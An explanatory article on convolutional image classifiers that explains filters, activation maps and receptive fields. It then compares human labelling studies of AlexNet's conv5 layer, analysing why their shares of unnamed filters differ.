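# Unlabelled and background-responsive filters in convolutional image classifiers

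## What is a filter, and what does it mean to label one?

A convolutional image classifier is a neural network that takes a photograph and returns a score for each category on a fixed list, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". Its basic component is the filter, a small grid of numbers that yields high values wherever a certain visual pattern occurs. Papers also call filters units, channels or neurons. A classifier contains hundreds or thousands of them, and training determines their patterns, so researchers have to find out afterwards what each filter responds to. They have tried for more than a decade to put the answers into words. Some filters are easy to name, such as one that responds to wheels or one that responds to grass. Others respond to several things with nothing obvious in common, and many get no name. In *Do semantic parts emerge in Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Gonzalez-Garcia,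 Modolo and Ferrari, 2016), annotators went through one layer of a well-known network, and most of its filters did not respond consistently to anything they could identify.

### From pixels to an activation map

A grey image is a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. Let 0 stand for black and 10 for white, and take this filter of three rows and three columns:

```
-1   0   1
-1   0   1
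-1   0   1
```

To apply the filter at one position, the network multiplies each of the filter's nine numbers, called weights, by the pixel underneath it and adds up the products. Suppose the left and middle columns of the patch are black (0) and the right column is white (10). Each row then gives (−1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 10) = 10, so the three rows total 30. On an all-white patch each row gives −10 + 0 + 10 = 0, and an all-black patch also gives 0. So this filter gives a large number where the image changes from dark to light, left to right, and zero where the brightness is even.

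Convolution repeats this sum at every position. In a 6 × 6 pixel image with three black columns on the left and three white ones on the right, the filter fits at four positions across and four down, so the sums form a 4 × 4 grid. Every row of the grid is 0, 30, 30, 0, and the two middle values mark the edge. Swapping black and white changes every row to 0, −30, −30, 0.

The network then adds a constant to each value (the bias, which training also sets) and applies a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a bias of zero, the first image keeps its 30s and the reversed image gives zeros everywhere. The filter now responds only to dark-to-light edges, and the network needs a second filter for light-to-dark ones. The ReLU's output is the filter's activation map, a grid with one response for each position and high values where the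 pattern is present.

A filter's weights can be learned from examples. *Convolutions for Images*, a section of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, demonstrates this with a two-pixel edge filter whose weights are 1 and −1. The code starts with two random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to shrink the difference between their output and the true filter's output. After ten rounds, the weights are 1.04 and −0.93. The filter in this exercise has its own target output, but in a real classifier only the final category scores have targets. Training adjusts all the filters together to bring those scores closer to the right answers, without tying any one filter to a word.

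### AlexNet and its conv5 layer

A layer contains many filters, each with its own activation map, and the next layer's filters take this stack of maps as input instead of pixels. A second-layer filter can therefore respond to a combination, such as a horizontal edge that meets a vertical one. Between some layers, the network also shrinks each map by pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

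Researchers did much of their hand labelling on AlexNet, the network with which Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won the 2012 ImageNet competition. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and the competition's training set held 1.2 million of them in 1,000 categories. AlexNet has five convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every input feeds every output. The last layer has 1,000 outputs, one per category.

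| Layer | Filters | Filter size | Activation map | Receptive field (pixels per side) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 96 | 11 × 11 | 55 × 55 | 11 |
| conv2 | 256 | 5 × 5 | 27 × 27 | 51 |
| conv3 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 99 |
| conv4 | 384 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 131 |
| conv5 | 256 | 3 × 3 | 13 × 13 | 163 |

The filters of conv1 apply directly to pixels, so anyone can view their weights as small colour pictures. The pictures in Dive into Deep Learning's *AlexNet and Learned Image Representations* show edges at various angles, fine stripes, and blobs of contrasting colour. The weights of a conv5 filter can't be viewed this way. The filter has 3 × 3 × 192 = 1,728 weights, because it takes 192 of conv4's maps as input, and each weight applies to a map produced by four layers of filters. To learn what a conv5 filter does, researchers have to study its responses. Conv5 is a natural layer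 to study because it is the last convolutional layer, so its filters represent the most complex patterns, and each response still corresponds to a place in the image.

How large a place is a matter of arithmetic. The receptive field of a response is the part of the input image that can affect it. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive a formula for its width:

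r = 1 + Σ (k − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

Here k is the width of a layer's filter or pooling window, and the stride is the number of positions it moves at each step. In AlexNet, the conv1 filters have a stride of four, and the two pooling steps before conv3 use windows three wide with a stride of two. For conv5 the sum is 1 + 10 + 8 + 32 + 16 + 32 + 32 + 32 = 163 pixels, in an input image 227 pixels wide. Neighbouring positions in a conv5 map are only 16 pixels apart in the image, so their receptive fields overlap almost completely. Another pooling step after conv5 widens the receptive field to 195 pixels. Later networks have much larger receptive fields. For two networks from 2015, Araujo and colleagues calculate 483 pixels for the final layer of ResNet-50 and 1,311 for Inception-v3, which is wider than the input image.

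In practice, most of that area has little effect on the response. Pixels near the centre of a receptive field influence the response through more paths than pixels at the edge. Luo, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, showed that influence falls off from the centre in a bell curve and that the effective field fills only a fraction of the theoretical one. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object detectors emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, measured this in AlexNet. They took the images to which a filter responded most strongly, covered a patch of 11 × 11 pixels at about 5,000 different positions in each, and recorded how much the response changed. For the pooled output of conv5, the region that affected the response averaged about 70 pixels across, compared with 195 in theory. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014)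 also suggests that the centre matters most, since places in images that produce similar features tend to have similar colours at the very centre of their receptive fields. A high value in a conv5 map is therefore decent evidence that the pattern lies near the corresponding point of the photograph, though it does not give the pattern's outline.

### Seeing what a filter responds to

The more common of two methods uses real photographs. Researchers run a collection of images through the network and rank them by the highest value in the filter's activation map for each image. The highest-ranked images are the filter's top images. Since a street scene may contain a car, a lamp post and a patch of sky, the researchers also highlight the active region by enlarging the activation map to the size of the photograph and overlaying it. Zhou and colleagues cut out the active regions and showed people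 60 of these cut-outs per filter. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues kept the whole photograph but darkened it, least where the response was strongest, and marked the maximum with a green square.

A filter's top images depend on the collection being ranked. Zhou and colleagues ranked about 200,000 pictures together, roughly half scenes and half single objects. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues ranked pictures of cars, cats, birds and so on separately, and took the ten strongest responses within each class. A filter that barely responds to cats still has ten top images of cats under the second method, but probably none under the first.

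The other method generates a synthetic image. A program starts with an arbitrary image, calculates how a small change in each pixel would alter the filter's response, changes the pixels in the direction that raises it, and repeats. This often produces noisy patterns that people cannot interpret, as Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) explain in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They used a refinement by Nguyen and colleagues that adds a second network, an image generator, which turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a realistic picture. The program then adjusts the list instead of the pixels. Over 200 steps, it searches for pictures that excite the filter strongly while staying realistic and varied. Gale and colleagues made 100 pictures for each filter. An earlier image that Nguyen and colleagues generated for one conv5 filter of AlexNet looks like a lighthouse.

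Top images can only show what is in the collection. When things usually appear together in photographs, such as a boat and water, it is hard to tell which one the filter responds to, even with highlighting. A synthetic image is not limited to the collection, but a generator that produces only realistic pictures adds regularities of its own, so part of what looks like a lighthouse may come from the generator rather than the filter. Both methods show only what produces the strongest responses, not the far more numerous images that produce a moderate response.

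### Labels, and filters without them

A filter's label is a word or phrase that a person or program proposes to describe what the filter responds to. It differs from an image's class label, which comes with the training data, records what the photograph shows, and is what the classifier is trained to predict. A filter's label is added after training, and there is no correct answer to check it against. The two kinds of label can also use different vocabularies. One of the two AlexNets that Zhou and colleagues studied had learned to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, with no information about the objects in them, but people named many of its filters after objects.

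Researchers want labels mainly to check what a classifier relies on. A high score for "cow" could come from the animal's head or from the pasture behind it, and a classifier that relied on the pasture would do badly with a cow on a beach. Researchers could tell the two cases apart if they had reliable labels for the filters and a measure of how much each filter adds to the score. A textbook chapter published by Manning gives medical imaging as an example of a field where people need this kind of check before they can trust a model.

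Every labelling procedure includes a test that a description must pass. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' procedure, an annotator looks at ten top images and judges whether the highlighted areas cover the same concept in at least seven. If they do, the annotator types in a name and files it under one of three headings: semantic part (a part of an object that people have a word for, such as a wheel or a leg), background, or other, which includes colours and textures. Otherwise, the annotator answers "no". Annotators could also answer "not sure", and the researchers discarded those cases.

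A filter is unlabelled if a given procedure found no concept for it that passed the procedure's test. A background filter has a label for surroundings such as grass, road or sky, because it responds consistently to them and not to the object that the classifier has to recognise.

A polysemantic filter responds strongly to two or more unrelated things. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) shows an example from the pooled output of an AlexNet-type network's last convolutional layer, with top images of dog faces and dot arrays. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found a conv5 filter that responds to wheels in pictures of cars, legs in pictures of cows and paws in pictures of cats. Such things may be less unrelated than they seem. Two eyes and a nose are three dark spots on a paler ground, so the filter may be detecting the same pattern in dog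 faces and dots. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that wheels, legs and paws may also share a more abstract stimulus that people are not aware of. A rival hypothesis, superposition, is that a network stores more features than it has filters, so some features have to share a filter.

Whether a filter is "unlabelled" depends on the labelling procedure, so the same filter can gain or lose a label when the procedure changes. Zhou and colleagues gave their annotators a form with a heading for simple elements and colours, so "horizontal lines" was an acceptable label. A study that accepted only semantic parts would leave a filter that responds to horizontal lines unlabelled. Zhou and colleagues also required the same concept in 75 per cent of the images, so a filter that shows one concept in 70 per cent of its top images would fail their test but pass that of Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues.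 A program that picks labels from a fixed list cannot return a concept that the list lacks. Labels can vary even within one study. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had each filter judged separately for each class of object, so a single filter can have the label "wheel" for cars and no label for birds.

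## What happened when annotators tried to name every filter in one layer?

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had people examine all 256 conv5 filters of an AlexNet, once for each of 16 object classes (4,096 questions in total), to find what fraction of the filters respond to any semantic part. They used human annotators because people can name any part they have a word for. PASCAL-Part, an existing set of photographs with hand-drawn outlines of object parts, leaves out many parts. For example, it has no outlines for car door handles, so a filter that responded to them would have seemed to respond to nothing.

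### The 4,096 questions

The network first learned ImageNet's 1,000 categories, like the original AlexNet. Other researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) for object detection, in which a program finds and classifies each object in a photograph. The network scores rectangular crops of the photograph for 20 classes of object plus background, so it is still a classifier. The fine-tuning probably made little difference to how many filters people could name, since an AlexNet without it did almost as well in the paper's separate test of how accurately filters detect parts.

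The experiment used 16 of the 20 classes: six kinds of animal (birds, cats, cows, dogs, horses and sheep), six kinds of vehicle (aeroplanes, bicycles, buses, cars, motorbikes and trains), and bottles, people, potted plants and television monitors.

For each question, annotators applied the seven-in-ten test to one filter's top images from one class. They could answer "yes, a semantic part", "yes, background", "yes, other", "no" or "not sure". The two annotators, whom the paper describes as experts, labelled eight classes each, so most answers rest on one person's judgement.

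### What the annotators answered

| Answer | Average share of filters per class | Filters out of 256 | Names that annotators typed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Semantic part | 7% | 18 | "face" (cat), "arm" (person), "wheel" (bicycle) |
| Background | 3% | 8 | "grass" (cow), "road" (motorbike) |
| Other | 10% | 26 | "white" (person), "legs and beak" (bird), "top with sky" (train) |
| No | 78% | 200 | none |
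| Not sure | about 2% | 5 | none |

The paper's text gives only the first four shares, which add up to 98 per cent. Gonzalez-Garcia's doctoral thesis, *Image context for object detection, object context for part detection* (2017), includes the experiment and charts the same distribution with a fifth segment for "not sure". That segment accounts for the remaining 2 per cent, allowing for rounding.

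The annotators found a name in about one case in five, and half of those names fell under "other". Most of these were colours and textures. The rest were regions that people can see but have no ordinary word for, such as the area between a dog's eyes and its nose, or a bird's legs together with its beak. Whether a filter counted as a "semantic part" or "other" therefore depended partly on vocabulary. If English had a common word for that area of a dog's face, the filter that responded to it would have counted towards the 7 per cent. The combined 20 per cent is less sensitive to vocabulary, because a description in several words was enough for a "yes".

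The 7 per cent also includes many repeats. Annotators named 59 of the 105 parts outlined in PASCAL-Part and, by the paper's count, 29 parts missing from it, including the spokes and hub of a bicycle and the neck and base of a bottle. (Parts are counted separately for each class, so a cow's belly and a sheep's belly are two parts.) There were 288 "semantic part" answers, from 18 filters in each of 16 classes, or about three filters for every part named.

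Some of these names may be too specific. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that several of the 29 additional parts turned up because they have distinctive shapes: the nose of an aeroplane resembles a cone, the rim of a motorbike's wheel is a circle, and a car's grille is a grid. But an annotator who sees ten aeroplanes with their noses highlighted will type "nose", and cannot tell whether the filter would respond equally well to a traffic cone. If the ten pictures had come from a mixed collection, the annotator might have named the same filter "cone".

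The choice of pictures probably affects the background share as well. Each crop contained the object with only a small margin around it, so the filters had much less grass, road or sky to respond to than in a whole photograph. The 3 per cent is best read as the share of filters that respond to background even in close-ups of objects.

### What the 78 per cent is a share of

The 78 per cent is an average over classes, so it is the share of the 4,096 pairs of filter and class that have no name. A filter that is unnamed for cats may have a good name for cars, so the result does not mean that 78 per cent of the 256 filters, or about 200, have no name for any class.

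A made-up example with three filters and three classes shows how much this can matter:

| | Bird | Car | Cat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filter A | no | "wheel" | no |
| Filter B | no | no | "ear" |
| Filter C | no | no | no |

Seven of the nine answers are "no", which is 78 per cent, but only one of the three filters, or 33 per cent, has no name for any class. If "ear" belonged to filter A instead of filter B, the share of "no" answers would still be 78 per cent, but two of the three filters would have no name for any class. The average over pairs therefore doesn't show how many filters have no name at all.

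The paper does not report how many of the 256 filters went without a name in all 16 classes. In the thesis, Gonzalez-Garcia found that 131 filters responded to a semantic part for at least one class, so the other 125 (49 per cent) never received the name of a part. Some of those 125 must have received a background name or an "other" name for at least one class, since these two answers together were nearly twice as common as "semantic part". The number of filters with no name for any class is therefore at most 125, and probably a good deal lower.

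How much lower the true figure is depends on whether the names cluster on the same filters. If 20 per cent of the pairs had been named at random, the chance of a filter having no name in any of the 16 classes would be 0.80^16, or about 3 per cent, which is seven filters. But the names do cluster. Part names reached 131 filters, whereas random placement would have reached about 176, and a filter with a part name for one class had one for about two classes on average. The true figure is therefore probably above seven, but the published numbers are not enough to narrow it down further.

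Even a flawless filter would get many "no" answers under this procedure. For example, six of the 16 classes have wheels, so a filter that responds only to wheels has nothing to detect in the other ten. The annotator still sees the filter's ten strongest responses for each of those ten classes, however weak, and none of them can show a wheel. Unless those weak responses fall on something consistent, the annotator answers "no" ten times out of 16, or 63 per cent of the time. A layer of such filters would look mostly unnamed. The paper's ablation results fit this explanation, since "no" answers were much rarer among the few filters that contribute most to the score of a class.

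Other features of the procedure make filters easier to name. Ten cats resemble one another more than ten photographs from a mixed collection do, so the highlighted areas are more likely to fall on the same thing in seven of them. The annotators also saw only the strongest responses. A filter that highlights faces in its top ten cats would be named "face" even if it responded to ears, fur and cushions in the next hundred. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues use this to explain why only 34 of the 105 outlined parts passed their stricter part-detection test, while 59 passed with the annotators.

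The two effects work in opposite directions, and the data don't allow a correction for either. The "no" answers also don't include reasons. A "no" could mean that the filter barely responds to the class, that its top ten splits evenly between two things, or that it responds to a regular pattern the annotator did not notice. The paper illustrates the answer with one filter on pictures of cars and another on pictures of potted plants, where the highlights fall on a variety of structures, but it does not break the "no" answers down any further.

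### How well the two annotators agreed

To check the answers, each annotator also worked through one class from the other's half, so both answered the same 512 questions across two classes, an eighth of the total. They chose the same one of the five answers for 79 per cent of these questions, which the paper calls high agreement.

With answers this lopsided, though, a lot of agreement comes free. Two people who both answer "no" 78 per cent of the time will often agree even if neither looks at the pictures. Cohen's kappa is a standard correction for this. It measures how far the agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the most that it could exceed chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The paper does not report it, but the average shares allow a rough estimate:

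chance agreement = 0.78² + 0.10² + 0.07² + 0.03² + 0.02² ≈ 0.625

kappa = (0.79 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.44

On a widely used scale, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as "moderate". The estimate is quite sensitive to its assumption that the two shared classes had the same mix of answers as the average class. Kappa would be about 0.56 if "no" made up 70 per cent of the answers in the shared classes, and about 0.22 if it made up 85 per cent.

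The same figures imply that the annotators agreed more often on "no" than on other answers. For 100 shared questions, each annotator would give 78 "no" answers and 22 others, making 156 and 44 between them, and they would disagree on 21 questions. Each disagreement involves at least one answer other than "no", so at most 23 of those 44 answers, or about half, can match the other annotator's. At most 21 of the 156 "no" answers can be part of a disagreement, so at least 135 of them, or about 87 per cent, must match.

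The "no" answers are fairly reproducible, but when one expert gave a particular type of "yes", the other had at most an even chance of giving the same answer. This estimate also assumes that the classes both experts labelled had average shares of each answer. If it is roughly right, a different pair of annotators might well have reached a similar overall percentage but named a noticeably different set of filters. This problem affects the count of 131 filters with a part name more than it affects the averages, because a single "yes" in any of 16 classes adds a filter to the count.

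The 79 per cent also measures only how often the annotators chose the same type of answer. If one annotator typed "leg" and the other typed "paw", both had chosen "semantic part", so the question counted as agreement. The paper does not report how often the names themselves matched.

### Hand labelling on newer networks

No published study appears to have asked people the same question, with "no" as a possible answer, about every filter in the last convolutional layer of a newer classifier. The closest is *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022), which presents a set of descriptions called MILANNOTATIONS. The set covers about 20,000 filters and similar units from seven networks, including all 256 conv5 filters of an AlexNet and all 2,048 filters in the final block of ResNet-152, a 152-layer classifier from 2015. Three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk,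 an online marketplace for small paid tasks, described each filter after looking at 15 top images with the active regions highlighted.

Annotators were asked to write one sentence summarising everything in the highlighted regions, and were told that these might show one thing or several. They had no option to say that the regions had nothing in common. Every filter therefore has three descriptions, and the collection can't be used to calculate a share of unlabelled filters to compare with the 78 per cent.

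Some of the descriptions suggest that workers might have answered "no" if they had been given that option. For one filter in ResNet-152's final block, the three workers wrote "long, thin objects", "brown snakes" and "chains, poles and animals". Under the AlexNet experiment's rules, the first would presumably have chosen "yes, other", and the third might well have chosen "no".

Hernandez and colleagues used BERTScore to measure how similar the workers' sentences were. BERTScore compares texts with a language model and gives identical sentences a score of 1. For networks trained on ImageNet, the average was 0.25 for AlexNet and 0.21 for ResNet-152. For versions trained to recognise scenes, the averages were 0.27 and 0.17. These averages cover several layers, and they are low partly because people can word the same idea in many ways. In both comparisons, people agreed somewhat less about the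 filters of ResNet-152, the newer network.

*Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024) used the collection to score programs that describe filters automatically, comparing each program's output with the workers' sentences. Giving every filter the same one-word description, "depictions", scored better than any of the programs' descriptions. The paper attributes this to noise and to disagreement among the workers, and concludes that the collection is an unreliable standard for comparing methods.

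People have also rated names for a full set of 2,048 filters in ResNet-50, a smaller relative of ResNet-152, but a program supplied the names. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), CLIP-Dissect proposed a description for each filter in the network's second-to-last layer, and three Mechanical Turk workers rated how well it fitted. The average rating was 3.65, where about 4 means "agree". When the researchers did some of the rating themselves, their average was lower, at 3.30. These averages mix good and bad fits, so they do not show how many filters lacked a suitable description. A low rating could also mean that the program picked a poor name for a filter that a person could have named easily.

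Specialists have labelled only samples of filters. In *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), Wu, Peck and colleagues asked two radiologists and a medical physicist to label filters from four networks they had fine-tuned to detect breast cancer, including AlexNet, ResNet-152 and Inception-v3. The experts judged whether a filter's top images showed any recognisable phenomenon and, if so, described it. They labelled 134 filters, because the layers had too many for three people to go through. Many of these showed a single phenomenon that radiologists know, such as calcified vessels. Some had no clear connection with breast cancer, and some mixed several phenomena, such as masses and calcifications. The paper does not give the size of each group, and the numbers would be hard to generalise anyway, because the researchers had chosen some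 of the filters for having top images that mostly contained cancer.

Early layers have been studied more completely. In 2020, researchers sorted the first 1,056 filters of InceptionV1, a 2014 network, into families such as curve detectors and fur detectors. These filters are in the network's first five layers, where the patterns are simpler than in a layer like conv5. The researchers planned whole articles on some of the filters but had looked at many others for only a few minutes, and they considered many of the families to be just convenient groupings.

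Size is one obstacle to repeating the AlexNet experiment on a larger network. The Mechanical Turk workers needed about 30 seconds per description, and at that pace 4,096 questions take 34 hours. With the same 16 classes, the 2,048 filters in ResNet-50's last block would require 32,768 questions and about 270 hours. That is a lot for two experts but feasible for a crowd, and it would cost about $2,600 at the eight cents per answer that Hernandez and colleagues paid. Covering all 1,000 ImageNet categories would take about two million questions and 17,000 hours.

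Sampling can reduce such costs. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) describes a study in which people judged the descriptions that five automatic methods had produced for filters and similar units. The researchers estimated that a straightforward version would cost $108,000, but they ran the study for $720, largely by calculating which images were most worth showing to the raters.

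## Why do other human studies leave far fewer filters unnamed?

In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' experiment, 78 per cent of the answers were "no". Other studies in which people named the filters of an AlexNet left between about a quarter and two-fifths of conv5 unnamed. Most of this gap probably comes from differences in method rather than differences between the networks. The 78 per cent counts pairs of filter and class, and counting whole filters from the same answers brings it below 50 per cent. The pictures people saw and the answers they could give probably explain much of the rest, but no one has varied these separately.

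### Studies that gave every filter a phrase

In 2014, Zhou and colleagues hired Mechanical Turk workers to annotate their two AlexNets, one trained on objects and the other on scenes. For each filter, a worker looked at the 60 cut-outs, typed their common theme, such as "car", "blue" or "vertical lines", and marked the images that did not fit. The worker then put the theme into one of six categories: simple elements and colours, materials and textures, regions and surfaces (such as road or grass), object parts, objects, or scenes. To check that workers were paying attention, the researchers included three images with strongly negative responses, and workers could not submit the form until they had marked all three as exceptions.

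A filter's precision was the share of its images that fitted the theme. In each layer, about 60 per cent of filters passed 75 per cent precision, or 45 of 60 images, and about 40 per cent did not. Zhou and colleagues give this one rough figure for all layers of both networks.

The form asked workers to type a theme for every filter. A filter in the 40 per cent therefore failed because a worker typed a theme and then rejected more than 15 of the images, not because a worker declared it meaningless. A worker who saw no clear theme could type a very broad one, or leave doubtful images unmarked, which also takes less effort. Either way, some filters would pass that an expert with a "no" button would have rejected.

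The same paper also reports that 115 of the 256 filters in the scene-trained network's pooled conv5 output did not detect objects. This is not a count of unnamed filters, since many of the 115 may still have had a good name. Zhou and colleagues suggest that some could represent textures or parts.

In *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) started with three workers' phrases for each filter, each with a confidence score. They kept the most common phrase or, if the workers disagreed, the one with the highest confidence. A second group of raters then saw the phrase next to 15 top images with the active patches highlighted, and voted on whether it described most of the patches.

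| Layer | Filters with a phrase that raters accepted | Share left without one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 41% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 51% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 36% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 33% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 24% |

The text around these counts mentions both a scene-trained and an object-trained AlexNet, but the counts add up to 1,376 filters, the number in one AlexNet. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), an earlier version of the work with the same counts, identifies it as the network trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. The 24 per cent therefore comes from a scene classifier, and the 78 per cent from a network trained to recognise objects.

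When raters voted again on the human phrases accepted for 194 conv5 filters, 91 per cent of the votes were positive. If a name had to pass both rounds, about 177 of these filters would still have one, and the unnamed share in conv5 would rise from 24 to roughly 31 per cent. In conv2, where only 76 per cent of the repeat votes were positive, it would rise from 51 to about 63 per cent. Zhou, Bau and colleagues think that people find objects and parts easier to identify than the textures that are common in lower layers.

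Hernandez and colleagues' *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* has no unnamed filters because workers had to describe every filter and there was no pass mark. About half of the 20,000 filters and similar units belong to classifiers (AlexNet and ResNet-152, each in an ImageNet and a scene version). The others come from two image generators and a vision transformer, a type of network not built from convolutional layers.

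Some of these filters would be hard to label under a rule that requires a single concept. For a filter in the scene-trained ResNet-152, the three workers wrote "plaid shirts and trees", "stripes and plaid shirts" and "plaid shirts, trees, bushes". They evidently agreed on what they saw, but it was more than one thing. For a filter in the ImageNet version, two of the phrases were "objects that are in pairs" and "two of the same object next to each other". These consistently describe an arrangement, which no list of objects and parts would include. Other phrases are uninformative, such as one worker's description of a conv5 filter in the ImageNet AlexNet as "yellow and green animals, food, instruments, and objects".

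### A study that named responses instead of filters

People can also name a network's responses one picture at a time. Hamidi-Haines, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Interactive Naming for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, did this for 12 of the 200 bird species in a classifier. For each species, a small additional network compressed the 4,096 values in the classifier's first fully connected layer into five features, with almost no change in accuracy. Annotators looked at these features rather than at single filters. Each feature combines many of the original values, and the additional network learned it specifically for that species.

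The researchers traced each feature back to the region of the picture that had activated it. For each picture, they kept the smallest set of these activation maps that accounted for at least 90 per cent of the positive evidence for the species. This left 1,502 maps from 691 pictures, or about two per picture.

Five annotators grouped the maps for each species and named the groups. They did not know which feature a map came from, and they could leave any map out. In most species, 20 to 40 per cent of the maps stayed unnamed, and the annotators largely agreed on which ones. The most common outcome was that all five named a map, and the next most common was that none did.

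Hamidi-Haines and colleagues then examined the maps left ungrouped. Some seemed to be noise, with highlights along the edge of the picture or on background with no clear meaning. Others made sense to the annotator but had too few similar maps to form a group, since the instructions ruled out concepts that applied to only one or two images. A map's strength also seemed to matter, because one map usually dominated the decision and the weaker ones were often too unclear to recognise.

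The maps of one feature could end up in several groups, so a feature could be hard to name even if few of its maps were unnamed. On average over the 12 species, 57 per cent of a feature's named maps fell into its most common group. With the unnamed maps included, that group would hold only about 35 to 45 per cent of the feature's maps. A typical feature would therefore fail a test that required one concept in seven pictures out of ten. This comparison is a little harsh, because the 57 per cent covers every picture in which the feature mattered, and the maps might be more consistent in the ten pictures where the feature was strongest.

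### The protocols side by side

| Study | Network and training task | Images shown | One class or all | Pass mark | Judges | Left unnamed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhou and colleagues, 2014 | Two AlexNets: objects, scenes | 60 cut-outs | All | Theme fits 75% of images | Crowd workers | About 40% of filters in each layer |
| Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2016 | AlexNet: objects, then object detection | 10 shaded crops | One class | Same concept in 7 of 10 | Two experts, half the classes each | 78% of filter–class pairs at conv5 |
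| Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017 | AlexNet: scenes | 15 with highlights | All | Phrase fits most patches | Crowd raters | 24% of filters at conv5 |
| Hamidi-Haines and colleagues, 2018 | Bird classifier, compressed features | All important maps | One species | Group of at least three maps | Five annotators | 20–40% of maps in most species |
| Hernandez and colleagues, 2022 | Seven networks, four of them classifiers | 15 with highlights | All | None | Three crowd workers per filter | None, by design |

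Only the studies of 2014, 2016 and 2017 report what share of filters, or of filter–class pairs, went unnamed in AlexNet's conv5. These studies differ in nearly every column, so comparing any two is not a controlled experiment. Some possible explanations can still be checked against the published numbers.

### Counting filters instead of pairs

Based on the count of part names in Gonzalez-Garcia's thesis, at most 49 per cent of filters have no name in any class. The change of unit therefore accounts for at least 29 points of the 54-point gap between 78 and 24 per cent. This explanation requires no assumption about how people judge pictures.

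Counting filters in this way makes each one more likely to be named, because it has 16 chances. Using a mixed collection of images has a similar effect. If a filter responds strongly to cars and weakly to everything else, nearly all of its top 60 images will show cars, and the annotator will never see the images in which it responds to nothing recognisable. It is therefore fairer to compare the 40 and 24 per cent with the figure of at most 49 per cent than with the 78 per cent.

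### Pictures from one class or from all

A mixed collection also lets people see images that produce much stronger responses. The top 60 of about 200,000 images are the top 0.03 per cent, whereas the top ten in a class of 500 are the top 2 per cent. For many filters, the class contains no images that produce a strong response.

There is some evidence that this matters. When Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues looked only at the filters that contributed most to a class's score, the share of "no" answers fell from 78 to 18 per cent, with the same annotators, pictures and pass mark. Annotators in the bird study also saw one class at a time, but they could name most of the maps, and each feature had been built for the species in question. Pictures of a single class therefore do not seem to be a problem as long as the filter has something to detect in them. Comparing influential filters with the rest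 is not a clean test, though, because they may differ in more than the strength of their responses.

Pictures of one class also make the names of whole objects much less useful. The 194 named conv5 filters in the 2017 study break down as follows:

| Type of name | Conv5 filters |
| --- | --- |
| Object | 114 |
| Texture | 23 |
| Scene | 21 |
| Part | 16 |
| Colour | 12 |
| Material | 8 |

Zhou and colleagues found 15 filters that respond to dogs in the ImageNet AlexNet. In a mixed collection, such a filter's top images are dogs, and the annotator types "dog". In a set of ten dog pictures, the annotator learns nothing from the presence of a dog. The highlights have to fall on the same thing in at least seven pictures, and if they cover a muzzle in some and a back in others, the annotator is likely to answer "no".

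Without the objects and scenes, 59 named filters remain, or 23 per cent of the layer, close to the 20 per cent named in an average class of the AlexNet experiment. The counts for parts are even closer, at 16 filters in the 2017 study and an average of 18 per class in the experts' answers. The agreement is probably partly luck, because the two networks learned different tasks and one set of figures is for filters while the other is for pairs. Still, it suggests that the experts were not unusually strict about parts, and that much of the difference is in names for larger things. No one appears to have tested this by showing the same people the same filters with both kinds of picture set.

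### Pass marks and the option to answer "no"

The pass marks differ more than they seem to, because the number of pictures matters as well as the percentage. Suppose that a filter shows one concept in 60 per cent of its strongest responses, and that each picture is an independent draw. Its chance of passing would be:

- 38 per cent if the rule is seven pictures out of ten
- about 1 per cent if the rule is 45 out of 60
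- 79 per cent if the rule is more than half of 15

The 2014 rule is by far the hardest for such a filter to pass, so a lenient pass mark can't explain why crowd workers that year named more filters than the two experts did. It could help explain why the unnamed share at conv5 was lower still in 2017, when the raters judged phrases from the same source for the same kind of scene network. That drop may be smaller than it looks, because the 2014 figure of "about 60 per cent in each layer" is rounded, and over all five layers the 2017 raters accepted 882 of 1,376 phrases, or 64 per cent.

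The option to answer "no" may well matter more than the percentage, but this is conjecture. The experts could decline to name a filter, whereas the 2014 workers had to produce a theme. The 2017 raters could vote against a phrase, but someone else had already thought of it, and accepting a plausible phrase is easier than coming up with one. None of these studies gave the same filters to two groups, one with a "no" option and one without.

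### Training task and judges

The training task is the only difference that a study has varied while keeping the rest of the procedure fixed. Zhou and colleagues used the same form for an AlexNet trained on objects and one trained on scenes, and their figure of about 60 per cent covers both. If training on scenes made filters vastly easier to name, a single figure would not fit both networks even roughly. Training on scenes could still have a moderate effect, since automatic scoring finds more distinct concepts in scene-trained networks.

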